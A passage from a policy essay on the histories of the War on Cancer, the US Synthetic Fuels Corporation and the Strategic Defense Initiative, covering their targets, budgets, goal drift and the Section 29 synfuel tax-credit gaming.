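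In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, the cancer specialist Otis Brawley writes that the project used mammography, or breast X-rays, before researchers had fully assessed it. The equipment varied widely in quality and radiation dose, and radiologists and pathologists had too little training to read the results. An expert later rechecked 506 very small growths that the project had diagnosed as cancer and found that 66 were not. Almost all of the 66 women with these growths had already been treated, which at the time usually meant removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes.

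This was premature scale-up, and unlike an idle fusion machine, it hurt people. According to the National Academies' history, other demonstration programs of the period were also premature, and NCI responded by concentrating on basic research, which it did best.

### Losing the war?

In 1986 NCI was aiming to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. That May, Bailar and Smith (1986) argued in *Progress Against Cancer?* that the rate was rising. Bailar had been a statistician at NCI, so the institute couldn't easily dismiss him as an outsider.

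| Measure | 1962 | 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| The same, adjusted for age | 170.2 | 185.1 | +9% |

Bailar and Smith thought the last row was the fairest measure. Cancer mostly kills older people, so an aging country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. To remove this effect, statisticians calculate what the death rate would have been if the mix of ages had never changed. The adjusted rate still rose 9% in twenty years. Bailar and Smith concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and that research should shift from treatment to prevention.

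Peter Greenwald of NCI replied in the Los Angeles Times article *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned* that no single statistic could sum up progress in research, prevention, screening and treatment. This is true, but when a mission's own target is a single statistic, it is fair to measure the mission against it.

Other critics wanted to leave out lung cancer, because without it overall cancer mortality fell rather than rose. Leaving it out is fair when judging how well researchers treated cancer, since smoking caused nearly all of the increase in lung cancer. But a national program to prevent cancer deaths can't ignore the largest cause of them. Critics also objected to combining age groups whose death rates were moving in different directions. Mortality had dropped notably among people under 30, but they accounted for only 1% or 2% of cancer deaths.

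The last reply was that doctors had not yet put recent discoveries into practice. This was more or less correct, and the cancer death rate has fallen since its peak in 1991. It was still reasonable to be suspicious in 1986, because a program can use this excuse forever.

At first the fall was small and disputed. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997), which Bailar wrote with the medical student Heather Gornik, put it at 1% between 1991 and 1994. The National Cancer Institute (1997) said it had calculated 2.6% the year before. Bailar had called the effort a "qualified failure" in 1986 and saw little reason to change his mind, the University of Chicago Chronicle (1997) reported. He now suggested spending two-thirds of the institute's budget on prevention, a figure he called a "rubber number" when The Cancer Letter asked where it came from.

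NCI missed the target for 2000. In 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced an even bolder goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The institute had already missed one deadline of its own and another set by enthusiasts, and it still had no clear way to reach the goal.

### How survival can rise while nobody lives longer

Bailar and Smith's second complaint was about the five-year survival rate, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. NCI liked to report this rate and had set a short-range goal of 50%. The reported rate, which is usually adjusted for deaths that would have happened without cancer, rose from 46.8% to 49.2% for white patients diagnosed between 1973 and 1978.

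Five-year survival can improve without any benefit to patients. Suppose that everyone with a certain cancer dies of it at 70. Doctors used to find it at 67, when symptoms appeared, so each patient lived three years after diagnosis and five-year survival was 0%. Then a screening test lets doctors find it at 60. Every patient now lives ten years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%, but they all still die at 70. Statisticians call this effect lead-time bias.

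Screening can also find growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused harm. If 100 people have dangerous tumors and 40 of them are alive after five years, five-year survival is 40%. If screening also finds 100 people with harmless growths, who all live, survival rises to 70% even though the same 60 people have died.

Both effects occur in practice. Bailar and Smith cited trials that offered lung cancer screening to some people and not to others. The screened groups had more diagnosed cancers, earlier diagnoses and much higher survival, but almost as many deaths. Reported breast cancers jumped in 1974 after the wives of the American president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease and more women went for screening, but breast cancer deaths didn't change.

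Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, checked how far this problem extends by comparing changes in five-year survival and death rates between 1950 and 1995 for the 20 most common types of solid tumor. Survival rose for all 20, while death rates fell for 12 and rose for the other 8. The correlation between the two changes was zero. But survival tended to improve most for the tumors that doctors were diagnosing more often, as one would expect if earlier and unnecessary diagnoses were raising the survival figures.

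Survival rates are the right measure in a trial that compares two treatments for patients at the same stage of disease, but not for comparing decades in which doctors found cancer in different ways. NCI's use of them for that purpose is a good example of accidental metric gaming. It probably chose the measure honestly, since the data were available and doctors think in terms of patients.

The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) led with five-year survival reaching 70%, up from about half in the mid-1970s, which its lead author called a "stunning victory." Some of the gain must come from earlier diagnosis. The society's figures for cancers that had already spread widely when doctors found them are more persuasive, because screening affects them less. Survival for these patients has doubled since the mid-1990s, from 17% to 35%, though better scans may have moved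 some healthier patients into the group.

### Fewer deaths after 1991

The death rate avoids these problems, and it has fallen a long way. For the Act's 50th anniversary, Tyler Kratzer and colleagues at the American Cancer Society compared 1971 with 2019. As UPI (2021) reported, they found 199 cancer deaths per 100,000 people in 1971, 215 at the peak in 1991 and 146 in 2019, a fall of 27% from 1971 and 32% from the peak. These rates are higher than Bailar's because they are age-adjusted to an older population. By 2023 the rate was 34% below its peak. The American Cancer Society estimates that there have been 4.8 million fewer cancer deaths since 1991 than if the rate had stayed at its peak.

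Cancer death rates improved late and unevenly. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) found that the overall rate in 2006 was only 11% lower than in 1970 for men and 6% lower for women. Death rates from pancreatic, esophageal and brain cancers were higher in 2019 than in 1971.

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the paper behind the society's announcement, credits the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but its summary does not divide the 4.8 million among them. The shares are clearer for particular cancers. Lung cancer deaths fell by 44% from their 1993 peak, mostly because the share of Americans who smoked dropped from 42% in 1965 to 14% in 2018. Screening accounted for about half of the decline in colon cancer deaths between 1975 and 2002, according to *50 years on, real progress in war against cancer* (Reinberg,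 2021). The American Cancer Society attributes the fall in breast cancer deaths to both screening and treatment. Treatment accounted for most of the progress against leukemia, and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, can now cure more than half of cases in which melanoma has spread, once one of the deadliest cancers.

The decline in smoking is hard to credit to the War on Cancer. Scientists had established before 1971 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and much of the decline came from taxes, smoke-free laws and public warnings. NCI supported some of this work, but the White House showed little interest. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and asked for publicity. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution.

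### Failed crusade or slow success

Critics in the late 1970s called the program "a medical Vietnam." Its defenders now point to the millions of deaths averted. The two sides use different standards, and the critics are plainly right if the program is judged by its target dates. Cancer had no cure in 1976, deaths were nowhere near halved by 2000, and people were still dying of cancer in 2015. The American Cancer Society expects it to kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026.

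The goal is harder to judge because it kept changing. Von Eschenbach said in The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971* that "cure" had been "a political word" and that doctors should stop using it. He preferred to talk about removing cancer as a threat to life, which includes preventing it and controlling it for years. This could be goal drift, since it is easier to claim success when the goal is vaguer. But scientists had learned that cancer is many diseases, and continuing to promise one cure would have been worse. The program has succeeded by the standard of the Act's modest wording, which called for better prevention and treatment sooner.

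The program may have been more cost-effective than its reputation suggests. *Cancer Research and the $90 Billion Metaphor* put NCI's spending since the Act at about $90 billion, when its budget was just over $5 billion a year. Adding what it has received since then gives a total of perhaps $180 billion, or less than $40,000 for each death averted. Research wasn't responsible for averting all of those deaths, but if it averted only a tenth, the cost was still under $400,000 per death averted, and American regulators routinely value a life at several million. This crude estimate ignores inflation and leaves out what patients, insurers and drug companies paid, which is far more than the government spent on research.

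Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the Act. NCI had existed since 1937, and its budget would probably have grown anyway. The extra money probably sped up basic biology. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that nobody in 1971 would have expected scientists to discover human cancer genes within ten years. But the patients who benefited most from this research often did so thirty or forty years later, through treatments that the original planners did not foresee.

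### The Moonshots and the budget in 2026

In 2016 Vice President Joe Biden, whose son had died of brain cancer the year before, launched the Cancer Moonshot, and Congress gave it $1.8 billion over seven years. Biden relaunched it as president in 2022, aiming to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years.

The target of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years improved on earlier targets that measured survival instead of deaths. It was also more realistic than the goal of halving deaths by 2000, but it was still ambitious. The rate would have to fall by about 2.7% a year, roughly twice as fast as the 1.3% or so it has averaged since 1991. One of the main causes of the decline, people quitting smoking, is also weakening, because far fewer Americans still smoke. The seven years of special funding ran out in 2023.

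NCI's ordinary budget has lasted much better than fusion's. It grew from $227 million in 1971 to about $6 billion in 2019, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. Voters fear cancer more than a shortage of fusion reactors, and NCI's money reaches many places. The Act authorized fifteen new cancer centers, and by 2021 there were 71 NCI-designated centers in 36 states and the District of Columbia. Having a center nearby benefits patients and helps members of Congress who want to defend the budget.

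That support faced its hardest test in 2025, when President Trump's administration proposed cutting the NIH by about 40% and NCI dissolved its communications team during a round of layoffs. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the proposed cut "so disturbing," according to The Cancer Letter. Congress rejected the cut and kept NCI's 2026 budget at roughly $7 billion. The American Cancer Society, which lobbies for research money, warned in January 2026 that threats to funding could still reverse the progress against cancer. Any reversal will be slow to show up in the death rate, as the benefits of the Act were.

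## Synthetic fuels, 1979 to 2007

The American synthetic fuels program was initially promised $88 billion, much more than cancer research, but lost that commitment in less than six years, whereas cancer research has kept its budget for half a century.

Synthetic fuel, or synfuel, is a substitute for oil or natural gas, usually made from coal or oil shale. Coal gives off a burnable gas when it reacts with steam and oxygen. Turning coal into a liquid is harder because it contains too little hydrogen, so engineers have to add more at high temperature and pressure. Oil shale is a rock that yields oil when heated. These methods were old by 1979. *Synthetic Fuels*, a magazine article from that year by the economists Joskow and Pindyck, pointed out that the British had made oil from shale in the 1850s, Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War and South Africa was still doing so.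 Unlike fusion and cancer research, the program therefore didn't have to wait for a scientific discovery, but it did have to make the fuel at a reasonable price, in plants bigger than any American company had built.

### How the target grew

In late 1978, strikes during the Iranian revolution cut the country's oil output from 6 million barrels a day to about 500,000 and stopped its exports. Other producers made up much of the loss, so world supply in early 1979 was only about 5% below normal. But American drivers panicked and kept their tanks full, and by summer there were lines at gas stations, truckers' strikes and some violence.

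*Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) uses White House papers and interviews to reconstruct how politicians turned the shortage into a synfuels program. Two congressional staffers who had visited South Africa's plants drafted a $2 billion plan to make 500,000 barrels a day, because the military used about that much. The House majority leader, Jim Wright, wanted something bolder and raised the plan to $3 billion and 2 million barrels a day by 1990. The Congressional Research Service concluded that even large subsidies would produce at most 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day by then. The House passed the bill anyway, 368 to 25, and the Senate began to consider spending $5 billion.

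In 1978 President Carter refused to increase the synfuels budget. In May 1979 his domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, wrote that Congress and the public wanted a "Manhattan-type project" on energy. In a speech on July 15, Carter proposed spending $88 billion on a corporation that would replace 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1990. A draft from two weeks before had said $40 billion. The $88 billion seems to have come from a forecast of how much a new tax on oil companies would raise. Officials did most of the economic analysis after the speech. They expected output of liquid fuel from coal to rise from 25,000 barrels a day in 1985 to 1 million in 1990, a schedule they called "hypothetical but plausible."

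Breetz calls this process "bidding up." Politicians wanted voters to see them doing something. Carter was also trying to end price controls on oil and tax the resulting profits, and a popular way of spending the revenue would make the tax easier to pass. This was not political capture in the usual sense, since no lobby had asked for a program this large. Oil companies and environmental groups opposed the program, and the coal industry had serious misgivings.

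Some members of Congress saw the problems early. At a June 1979 hearing, which the U.S. Senate published as *Synthetic Fuel Production* (1979), Senator William Proxmire rejected comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the wartime synthetic rubber program. He said that the country had no alternative to synthetic rubber during the war and worried less about its budget, whereas in 1979 it had many alternatives to synfuels, including using less energy. He thought the American supersonic airliner, which Congress had canceled after private investors declined to pay for it, was a better comparison.

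### Ten plants in seven years

The Energy Security Act, which Carter signed on June 30, 1980, set a national goal of at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the 1992 goal as 1.5 million, but the figure in the text of the *Energy Security Act* (1980) is 2 million.

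The Act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an independent federal body that would help private companies build plants. Its preferred tool was a price guarantee: if a company's fuel sold for less than an agreed price, the government would pay the difference. The corporation could also promise to buy the fuel, guarantee a company's loans or lend it money. If these measures failed, it could enter joint ventures or build up to three plants of its own.

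The Act provided $20 billion of the $88 billion at once, minus up to $5.2 billion for synfuels projects under other programs. The other $68 billion needed a further vote. Before asking for it, the corporation had to report to Congress on whether the plants it had already supported were technically and economically feasible. This precaution was sensible, but the report wasn't due for four years, which left only three years until the first production target.

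The corporation could not have met the target because a plant that made 50,000 barrels of fuel a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, as Hans Landsberg, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, explained in its magazine, Resources, in 1986.

500,000 barrels ÷ 50,000 barrels per plant = 10 plants

10 plants × $3.5 to $4.5 billion = $35 to $45 billion

This was about twice the money available at once. Private companies were supposed to pay part of the cost, so the price alone did not rule out the target. But each plant would have covered about a square mile, employed perhaps 4,000 people and used 7 million tons of coal a year, as much as a very large power station. The corporation had to find ten acceptable sites quickly, and all ten plants had to run at full capacity by 1987. They would have operated at temperatures above 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit and at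 about 200 times normal air pressure. When Landsberg was writing, nobody had built such a plant or tested the technology at that size.

Meeting the 1992 target would have required forty such plants, at a cost of $140 billion to $180 billion, and about 280 million tons of coal a year to supply them. Harry Perry, a consultant at the same institute, had calculated in *Resources* that a similar amount was about twice the output of the country's fifty largest coal mines.

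Even these cost figures were probably too low. In 1982 Exxon withdrew from Colony, a Colorado project meant to produce 45,000 barrels of shale oil a day, after the estimated cost more than doubled from $3.5 billion. Landsberg and Michael Coda, in Resources (1983), put the new estimate at more than $150,000 for each barrel of daily capacity. At that price, meeting the 1987 target would have cost over $75 billion.

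Congress had passed a law requiring synthetic fuel production to expand too early. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, who compared six federal technology programs, judged this expansion technically infeasible, partly because the country had too few engineers and construction workers.

### What the government got

The corporation started slowly. Carter filled its board with temporary appointees, and under President Reagan the new board had no quorum until October 1981. The Act had asked the corporation both to produce a lot of fuel quickly and to try many different technologies, and its leaders couldn't decide between the two. By the end of 1982, every proposal from the first round of applications had failed. Companies were building only two major synfuels plants, and both had received government help before the corporation existed. At full output they would make the equivalent of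 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 target.

Four projects got further than the rest.

| Project | Product | Government support | Condition in early 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, for generating electricity | $120 million price guarantee | Running well since 1984 |
| Unocal, Colorado | Oil from shale | $400 million price guarantee | Technical problems prevented normal operation |
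| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee | Under construction |
| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal | $1.5 billion loan guarantee | Running, but its private owners had left |

Great Plains worked technically but failed financially. It began commercial production in late 1984, but its owners decided that it would lose money without more government aid. The Department of Energy, which had guaranteed the $1.5 billion loan, refused to change the terms. The owners defaulted in 1985, leaving the department to run a plant that couldn't compete. In 1988 the department sold it to a local electricity cooperative for a small fraction of the construction cost, and the plant went on making gas for decades.

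Unocal's shale plant worked much worse but exposed taxpayers to less risk because it had a price guarantee, under which the government pays nothing until the company delivers fuel. With a loan guarantee, the government has to repay the debt even if the plant never sells anything. The fusion milestone program of 2023 has the same advantage as a price guarantee.

Cool Water and Dow's plant, which opened in 1987, both ran for several years and gave engineers useful experience turning coal into gas. But the crisis of 1979 had been a shortage of liquid fuel, and none of the three coal plants made motor fuel. Rudolph (2025) notes in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* that the corporation closed "without producing a single oil-from-coal plant."

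### Cheaper oil and closure

The plan assumed that oil would keep getting more expensive. According to the Heritage Foundation, forecasters in the Carter years expected a barrel to cost about $115 by 1990, before adjusting for inflation. At that price, companies could have sold synfuel at a profit even if it cost $92 a barrel to produce, as a later estimate suggested. But oil prices began to fall in 1981, and by 1985 many analysts expected oil to cost less than $50 a barrel in 1990. Companies would then lose more than $40 on every barrel of synfuel.

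Companies dropped out, and the corporation had trouble finding good replacements. It could support only projects that were unable to get credit elsewhere. This rule kept the government from paying for plants that companies would have built anyway, but it also limited the corporation to projects that lenders had already turned down.

The corporation's managers made things worse. Landsberg mentions repeated infighting over personalities and administration, and Time described the corporation as "mired in mismanagement." In 1984 Congress cut its spending authority by nearly half and finally removed the production target. Under the original law, the corporation would "in no event" close before September 1992, but in December 1985 Reagan signed a bill to close it by mid-April 1986.

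Funding collapsed here too, but this was easier to defend than the cuts to fusion, because cheap oil makes a commercial synfuels plant a bad investment without making a fusion experiment less informative. Landsberg and Coda thought the corporation's delays may have been fortunate. If it had quickly started several large plants, the government might have had to choose between paying off its guarantees and spending still more to finish the plants.

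The corporation also depended on a public mood that didn't last. *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies*, a study of the program published the year it closed, concluded that governments are unlikely to sustain such long-term efforts without a lasting crisis or a profound change in the market. The gas lines of 1979 were gone long before Cool Water, the first plant the corporation supported, began operating in 1984.

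### A better program, or none

Landsberg thought the program had gone wrong before oil prices fell. He believed its main goal should have been to learn about synfuels, and that the production target distorted the effort. The budget came from rough calculations about tax revenue, and so much money encouraged Congress to think about production instead of research. The corporation's managers then behaved like investment bankers, checking whether applicants were creditworthy when they should have been managing innovation.

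The last criticism is a little unfair to the managers, because the main powers Congress had given the corporation were lending money and guaranteeing prices, and an agency with those powers will naturally hire people who know about finance. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a critic of such subsidies, the Congressional Research Service described the corporation in 1983 as working "primarily as an investment bank."

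The alternative was a program of "information and insurance." The government would have paid for plants that used many different technologies and were just large enough to reveal problems with engineering, cost and health. These plants would have added little to the fuel supply, but American companies would have known how to build bigger ones if imports ever collapsed. Opponents said at the time that a small program would not send the right signal to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Landsberg and Coda replied that the large program had sent a much worse signal by nearly collapsing.

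For this reason, Landsberg also thought abolishing the corporation could be unwise. Coal was plentiful, oil would eventually become expensive again, and companies focused too much on current prices to prepare for that on their own. The government kept only about $50 million a year for synfuels research, plus $400 million over three years for cleaner ways of burning coal. Landsberg worried that one badly designed program had tarnished the whole idea of synfuels. The subtitle of a later case study by Diaz Anadon and Nemet, *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, expresses the same worry with the phrase "the Long-term Consequences of Perceived Failures."

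Joskow and Pindyck argued in 1979 that the government should not subsidize commercial synfuels plants at all. The fuel cost roughly twice as much as ordinary oil and gas, and energy companies were in the best position to judge whether it was worth making. Taxpayers shouldn't have to fund plants that those companies wouldn't risk their own money on. Private investors could afford the plants, since companies had raised similar sums for projects such as the Alaskan pipeline.

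They also had a cheaper way to reduce imports. The government was holding the price of American oil far below the world price, which encouraged people to use more and companies to produce less. According to Joskow and Pindyck, these policies accounted for 4 to 6 million of the 8 or 9 million barrels the country imported each day. Ending price controls might therefore have reduced imports by more than the Act's entire production target for 1992, without any subsidy.

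This part of their case holds up well. Carter began lifting the controls in 1979, and Reagan removed the rest in 1981. By 1983 Americans were using less oil, partly because the economy was weak and partly because they were using energy more efficiently.

Their case against subsidizing plants is less convincing. They accepted Arrow's argument that companies underinvest in basic research, but said it didn't apply here because the technologies were already well understood. Exxon's doubled estimate and Unocal's broken plant suggest that companies did not know what a large plant would cost or whether it would run. Finding out would have helped every other company considering one. That is a good reason for the government to share the cost of a few test plants, but not to promise 2 million barrels a day.

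Some of the critics came close to this position. The Heritage Foundation opposed any federal role in commercial plants but accepted modest federal spending on small-scale tests of the technology. Landsberg wanted the government to do more, but almost everyone who looked at the program in the mid-1980s agreed that it should have been much smaller and should have tried to learn something before producing fuel in bulk.

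### Coal that counted as synthetic fuel

One synfuels subsidy lasted more than twenty years longer than the corporation. In 1980 Congress had also created a tax credit, known as Section 29, for companies that produced fuel from unusual sources, including solid synthetic fuel from coal. The regulations required a synthetic fuel that "differs significantly in chemical composition" from the coal used to make it, so a change in physical form alone did not qualify.

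Companies found a cheap way to claim the credit. A ruling from the IRS, the federal tax agency, describes a typical plant. A conveyor belt carries coal into a mixer with a secret chemical reagent, and a machine presses the mixture into briquettes. The owners submitted an expert's report saying that the coal had changed significantly, and the IRS ruled that the product qualified. In a letter about the credit, the IRS said that it had reviewed such a report in every case, each written by the company's own experts.

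Briquettes were useful because they turned coal dust and waste into something worth burning, but some owners soon stopped making them. *Section 29 tax credits come under fire*, on the legal site projectfinance.law, reported that these owners were moving plants close to power stations and adding chemicals to coal that the stations would have burned anyway. A consultant told Reason magazine in *The Ghost of Energy Crisis Past* that "you can spray anything you want on it," as long as the IRS had approved the plant.

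Ordinary coal companies were furious because they couldn't compete with rivals who received about $25 a ton from the government. Kentucky's governor, Paul Patton, called the use of the credit "an outrage." The plants' owners replied that the coal lobby was just trying to put them out of business. Both sides had strong political support, according to projectfinance.law's *IRS Reopens Synfuel Window*, and in 2001 the IRS adopted a compromise that let the credits continue.

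In 2003 the IRS stopped issuing rulings while it checked the science. It found that the companies' test methods were valid if applied consistently and without bias, but that the processes it had been approving did not change coal enough to satisfy the law. It decided to resume issuing rulings anyway because investors had relied on the earlier ones. In *LMSB Industry Director Directive*, a memo to IRS staff, Scott (2004) said that if a company already had a ruling, examiners looking into the chemical change only had to confirm that the company was following the approved process.

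This was an unusually clear case of metric gaming. Congress wanted to replace imported oil, but it paid by the ton for fuel that met a chemical definition. Companies produced more and more of this fuel, which replaced ordinary coal instead of oil. The IRS then weakened the measure further by accepting the use of an approved procedure in place of the chemical change the law required.

*The Wages of Synfuels*, by the journalist Hogan, counted 55 plants earning credits worth as much as $1 billion a year. *'Synfuel' scheme provides industry with billions in tax breaks*, a summary of a Time investigation, put the total at $9 billion over several years. That is more than three times the combined value of the guarantees for Cool Water, Unocal, Dow and Great Plains, or nearly twice after adjusting for inflation.

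By 2007, treated coal had become the main beneficiary of the alternative fuels credit, according to *Federal Financial Interventions and Subsidies in Energy Markets 2007*, a report by the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). Power stations received about $2.2 billion in support for burning it that year. The EIA put this at $29.81 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with $23.37 for wind and $0.44 for untreated coal.

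Under the law, the credit would shrink if oil became expensive enough, since real synfuel could then compete without help. When oil prices approached that level in 2005, the industry's allies in Congress tried to base the credit on the lower 2004 price. A company with a genuine substitute for oil would normally welcome expensive oil, but these companies were selling coal and depended on the credit. Their credit expired on December 31, 2007, as the law had already specified.

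## The Strategic Defense Initiative and its successors, 1983 to 2026

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation was still struggling to find projects worth supporting when President Reagan announced a much harder mission. In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." About 80% of the speech was on other subjects, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), but the rest led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars.

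Until then the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate against any country that attacked it. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, conceded that this had helped to prevent nuclear war for more than three decades. He wanted to stop incoming missiles instead, but warned that developing the means to do so would probably take decades. Like the National Cancer Act, the speech set no deadline.

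### What a full defense had to do

The Soviet Union had about 1,400 long-range missiles on land and 950 on submarines, which together could carry roughly 8,000 warheads. A defense that stopped 90% of a full attack would still let about 800 warheads through. Because one warhead can destroy the center of a city, a defense of the population had to be almost perfect.

Planners hoped to get close to perfection by attacking the missiles in layers. A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. It then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about twenty minutes and fall through the atmosphere in about one. Suppose the defense had a layer of weapons for each of these stages, and each layer stopped 80% of the warheads that reached it:

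8,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 64 warheads get through

This assumes that the layers fail independently. If one software fault or one Soviet trick defeats all three, far more than 64 will arrive.

The first layer is the most valuable, because a missile with its engines burning is easy to see and may be carrying ten warheads. But hitting it in time practically requires weapons in space. The middle layer has more time but must tell warheads from decoys, and in space a light balloon travels just like a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. A panel of the Army Science Board reviewed this problem and could not say whether a defense could solve it, which it blamed on "an inadequate information base."

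The United States had abandoned one missile defense system before SDI. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history of SDI by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), recounts that a site in North Dakota became fully operational in October 1975. The military shut it down four months later, judging that it was not worth its cost once Soviet missiles carried several warheads each.

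### How the goal changed

SDI began as a research program. The organization created in April 1984 to run it was supposed to learn enough for a future president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to build a missile defense. The program's aim then changed several times.

| Date | Aim | Attack it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Make nuclear missiles useless | The whole Soviet arsenal |
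| September 1987 | Phase I, to strengthen deterrence | Part of a massive Soviet attack |
| April 1990 | Phase I, redesigned around Brilliant Pebbles | Part of a massive Soviet attack |
| January 1991 | Protection against limited strikes | Accidental, unauthorized or small attacks from anywhere |
| May 1993 | Theater defense first | Shorter-range missiles fired at troops and allies |

Phase I came out of meetings in the fall of 1986 between the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his top advisers. The military reportedly wanted it to stop about 30% of the first wave of warheads, enough to leave Soviet planners unsure which targets they would destroy but not enough to protect the population. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned in 1987 that the design was still at an early stage and that significant technical problems remained. Weinberger approved the next stage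 of development that September.

The estimated cost of Phase I then fell 62%, from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989. About half of the reduction came within three months in 1988. Redesign accounted for some of it, but GAO reported that officials had also cut the number of weapons and changed their cost-estimating models. The lower estimate offers little reassurance, since nobody has built the system.

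Brilliant Pebbles, the main redesign, called for thousands of small interceptors orbiting separately, each with its own sensors and enough computing power to operate independently. Earlier plans had put several interceptors on each large satellite, which would have been expensive and easy to attack.

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush refocused the program on defending against limited strikes, which in practice meant up to about 200 warheads. That December Congress told the Pentagon to prepare a ground-based defense and better protection for troops, and kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the first deployment. In May 1993 President Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, declared "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the organization.

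The later changes are easy to defend because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Iraq had fired short-range missiles at American troops and allies in the Gulf War. But Phase I looks like goal drift. The Soviet arsenal was as large as ever when Weinberger approved it, and officials were replacing a shield for the population with a system to reinforce the deterrence that Reagan had hoped to make unnecessary. They called Phase I the first step toward his goal, but the later steps depended on beam weapons that didn't exist.

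By the end of the 1993 budget year, the government had spent $30.4 billion on SDI, or very roughly $80 billion at today's prices. Congress had given the SDI organization an average of 29% less than it requested each year. Fusion's defenders also complain about underfunding, but in SDI's case GAO blamed the executive branch, which kept starting projects on the assumption that it would get its full request. Starlab, an experiment in aiming beam weapons, cost $600 million before the organization canceled it to save other projects.

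SDI nearly scaled up too early as well. In 1990 its managers planned for the president to decide in 1993 whether to deploy the system, although they had just changed the whole design and would not have tested the parts together by then. They later postponed the decision.

### Beam weapons and the physicists

In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons, which attack targets with beams of light or particles. The study group, which had access to classified research, calculated how far each technology was from what a missile defense would need. Chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power, excimer lasers needed at least 10,000 times more energy in each pulse, and particle accelerators needed about 100 times more voltage. Much of the basic physics of the X-ray laser, which a nuclear explosion would power, was still unproven.

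The society concluded that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. The SDI organization called this unduly pessimistic. Scientists from the weapons laboratories also attacked the study, as did Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee.

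The physicists were right, and may even have been optimistic. SDI spent $5.2 billion on directed energy through 1993 without producing a weapon. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) shows that the program spent $1.24 billion on large ground-based lasers, 28% less than the $1.72 billion planned in 1984. The program then handed the remaining laser project to the Army, which budgeted nothing for it. A bigger budget would have helped, but the shortfall was small compared with the 10,000-fold technical gap.

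### Could anyone trust the software?

Computers would have had to run the battle, because people could not have tracked thousands of objects and assigned weapons to them within minutes. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, resigned from a panel on computing for SDI. In essays published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

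His argument starts from a difference between software and most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will also hold 15, but a program that handles 10 targets and 20 targets can still crash at 15 because of one mistyped character. Large programs have so many possible states that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Programmers therefore make software reliable mostly by letting people use it and fixing what breaks.

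Large programs almost never work the first time, but SDI's software would have to. Nobody could stage a realistic test with thousands of missiles and nuclear explosions, and the real battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The programmers also wouldn't know exactly what the software had to recognize, because the Soviet Union would choose the missiles, decoys and tactics, and parts of the computer network would be under attack.

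Parnas argued that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its own nuclear weapons, though he didn't claim that it would certainly fail. He also argued that the Soviet Union would have to assume that the system might work and build more missiles. Deterrence would therefore remain in place and the arms race would get worse. Tests of AI models raise a similar worry about situations that testers cannot stage.

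The panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport group, replied in December 1985 by blaming the contractors' designs, which depended on tight central control. It preferred many battle stations that could act largely on their own, so that engineers could test each one separately and one failure would not bring down the rest. Parnas answered that the stations would still have to share information to avoid wasting shots on the same target. If they all ran the same program, they could also fail in the same way.

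Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network as a huge computer system that worked very reliably. But engineers had improved the network over decades of daily use, which Parnas said a missile defense would lack. The network was also more fragile than it looked. In January 1990 a single software error spread from switch to switch and blocked about half of AT&T's long-distance calls for nine hours.

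Other defenders said the software needn't be perfect, because even a partly effective defense would discourage an attack. This is a good argument for Phase I, since an attacker who expects to lose an unknown share of its warheads may well hesitate. But it gives up Reagan's goal, because people living under the shield need to know that it will work.

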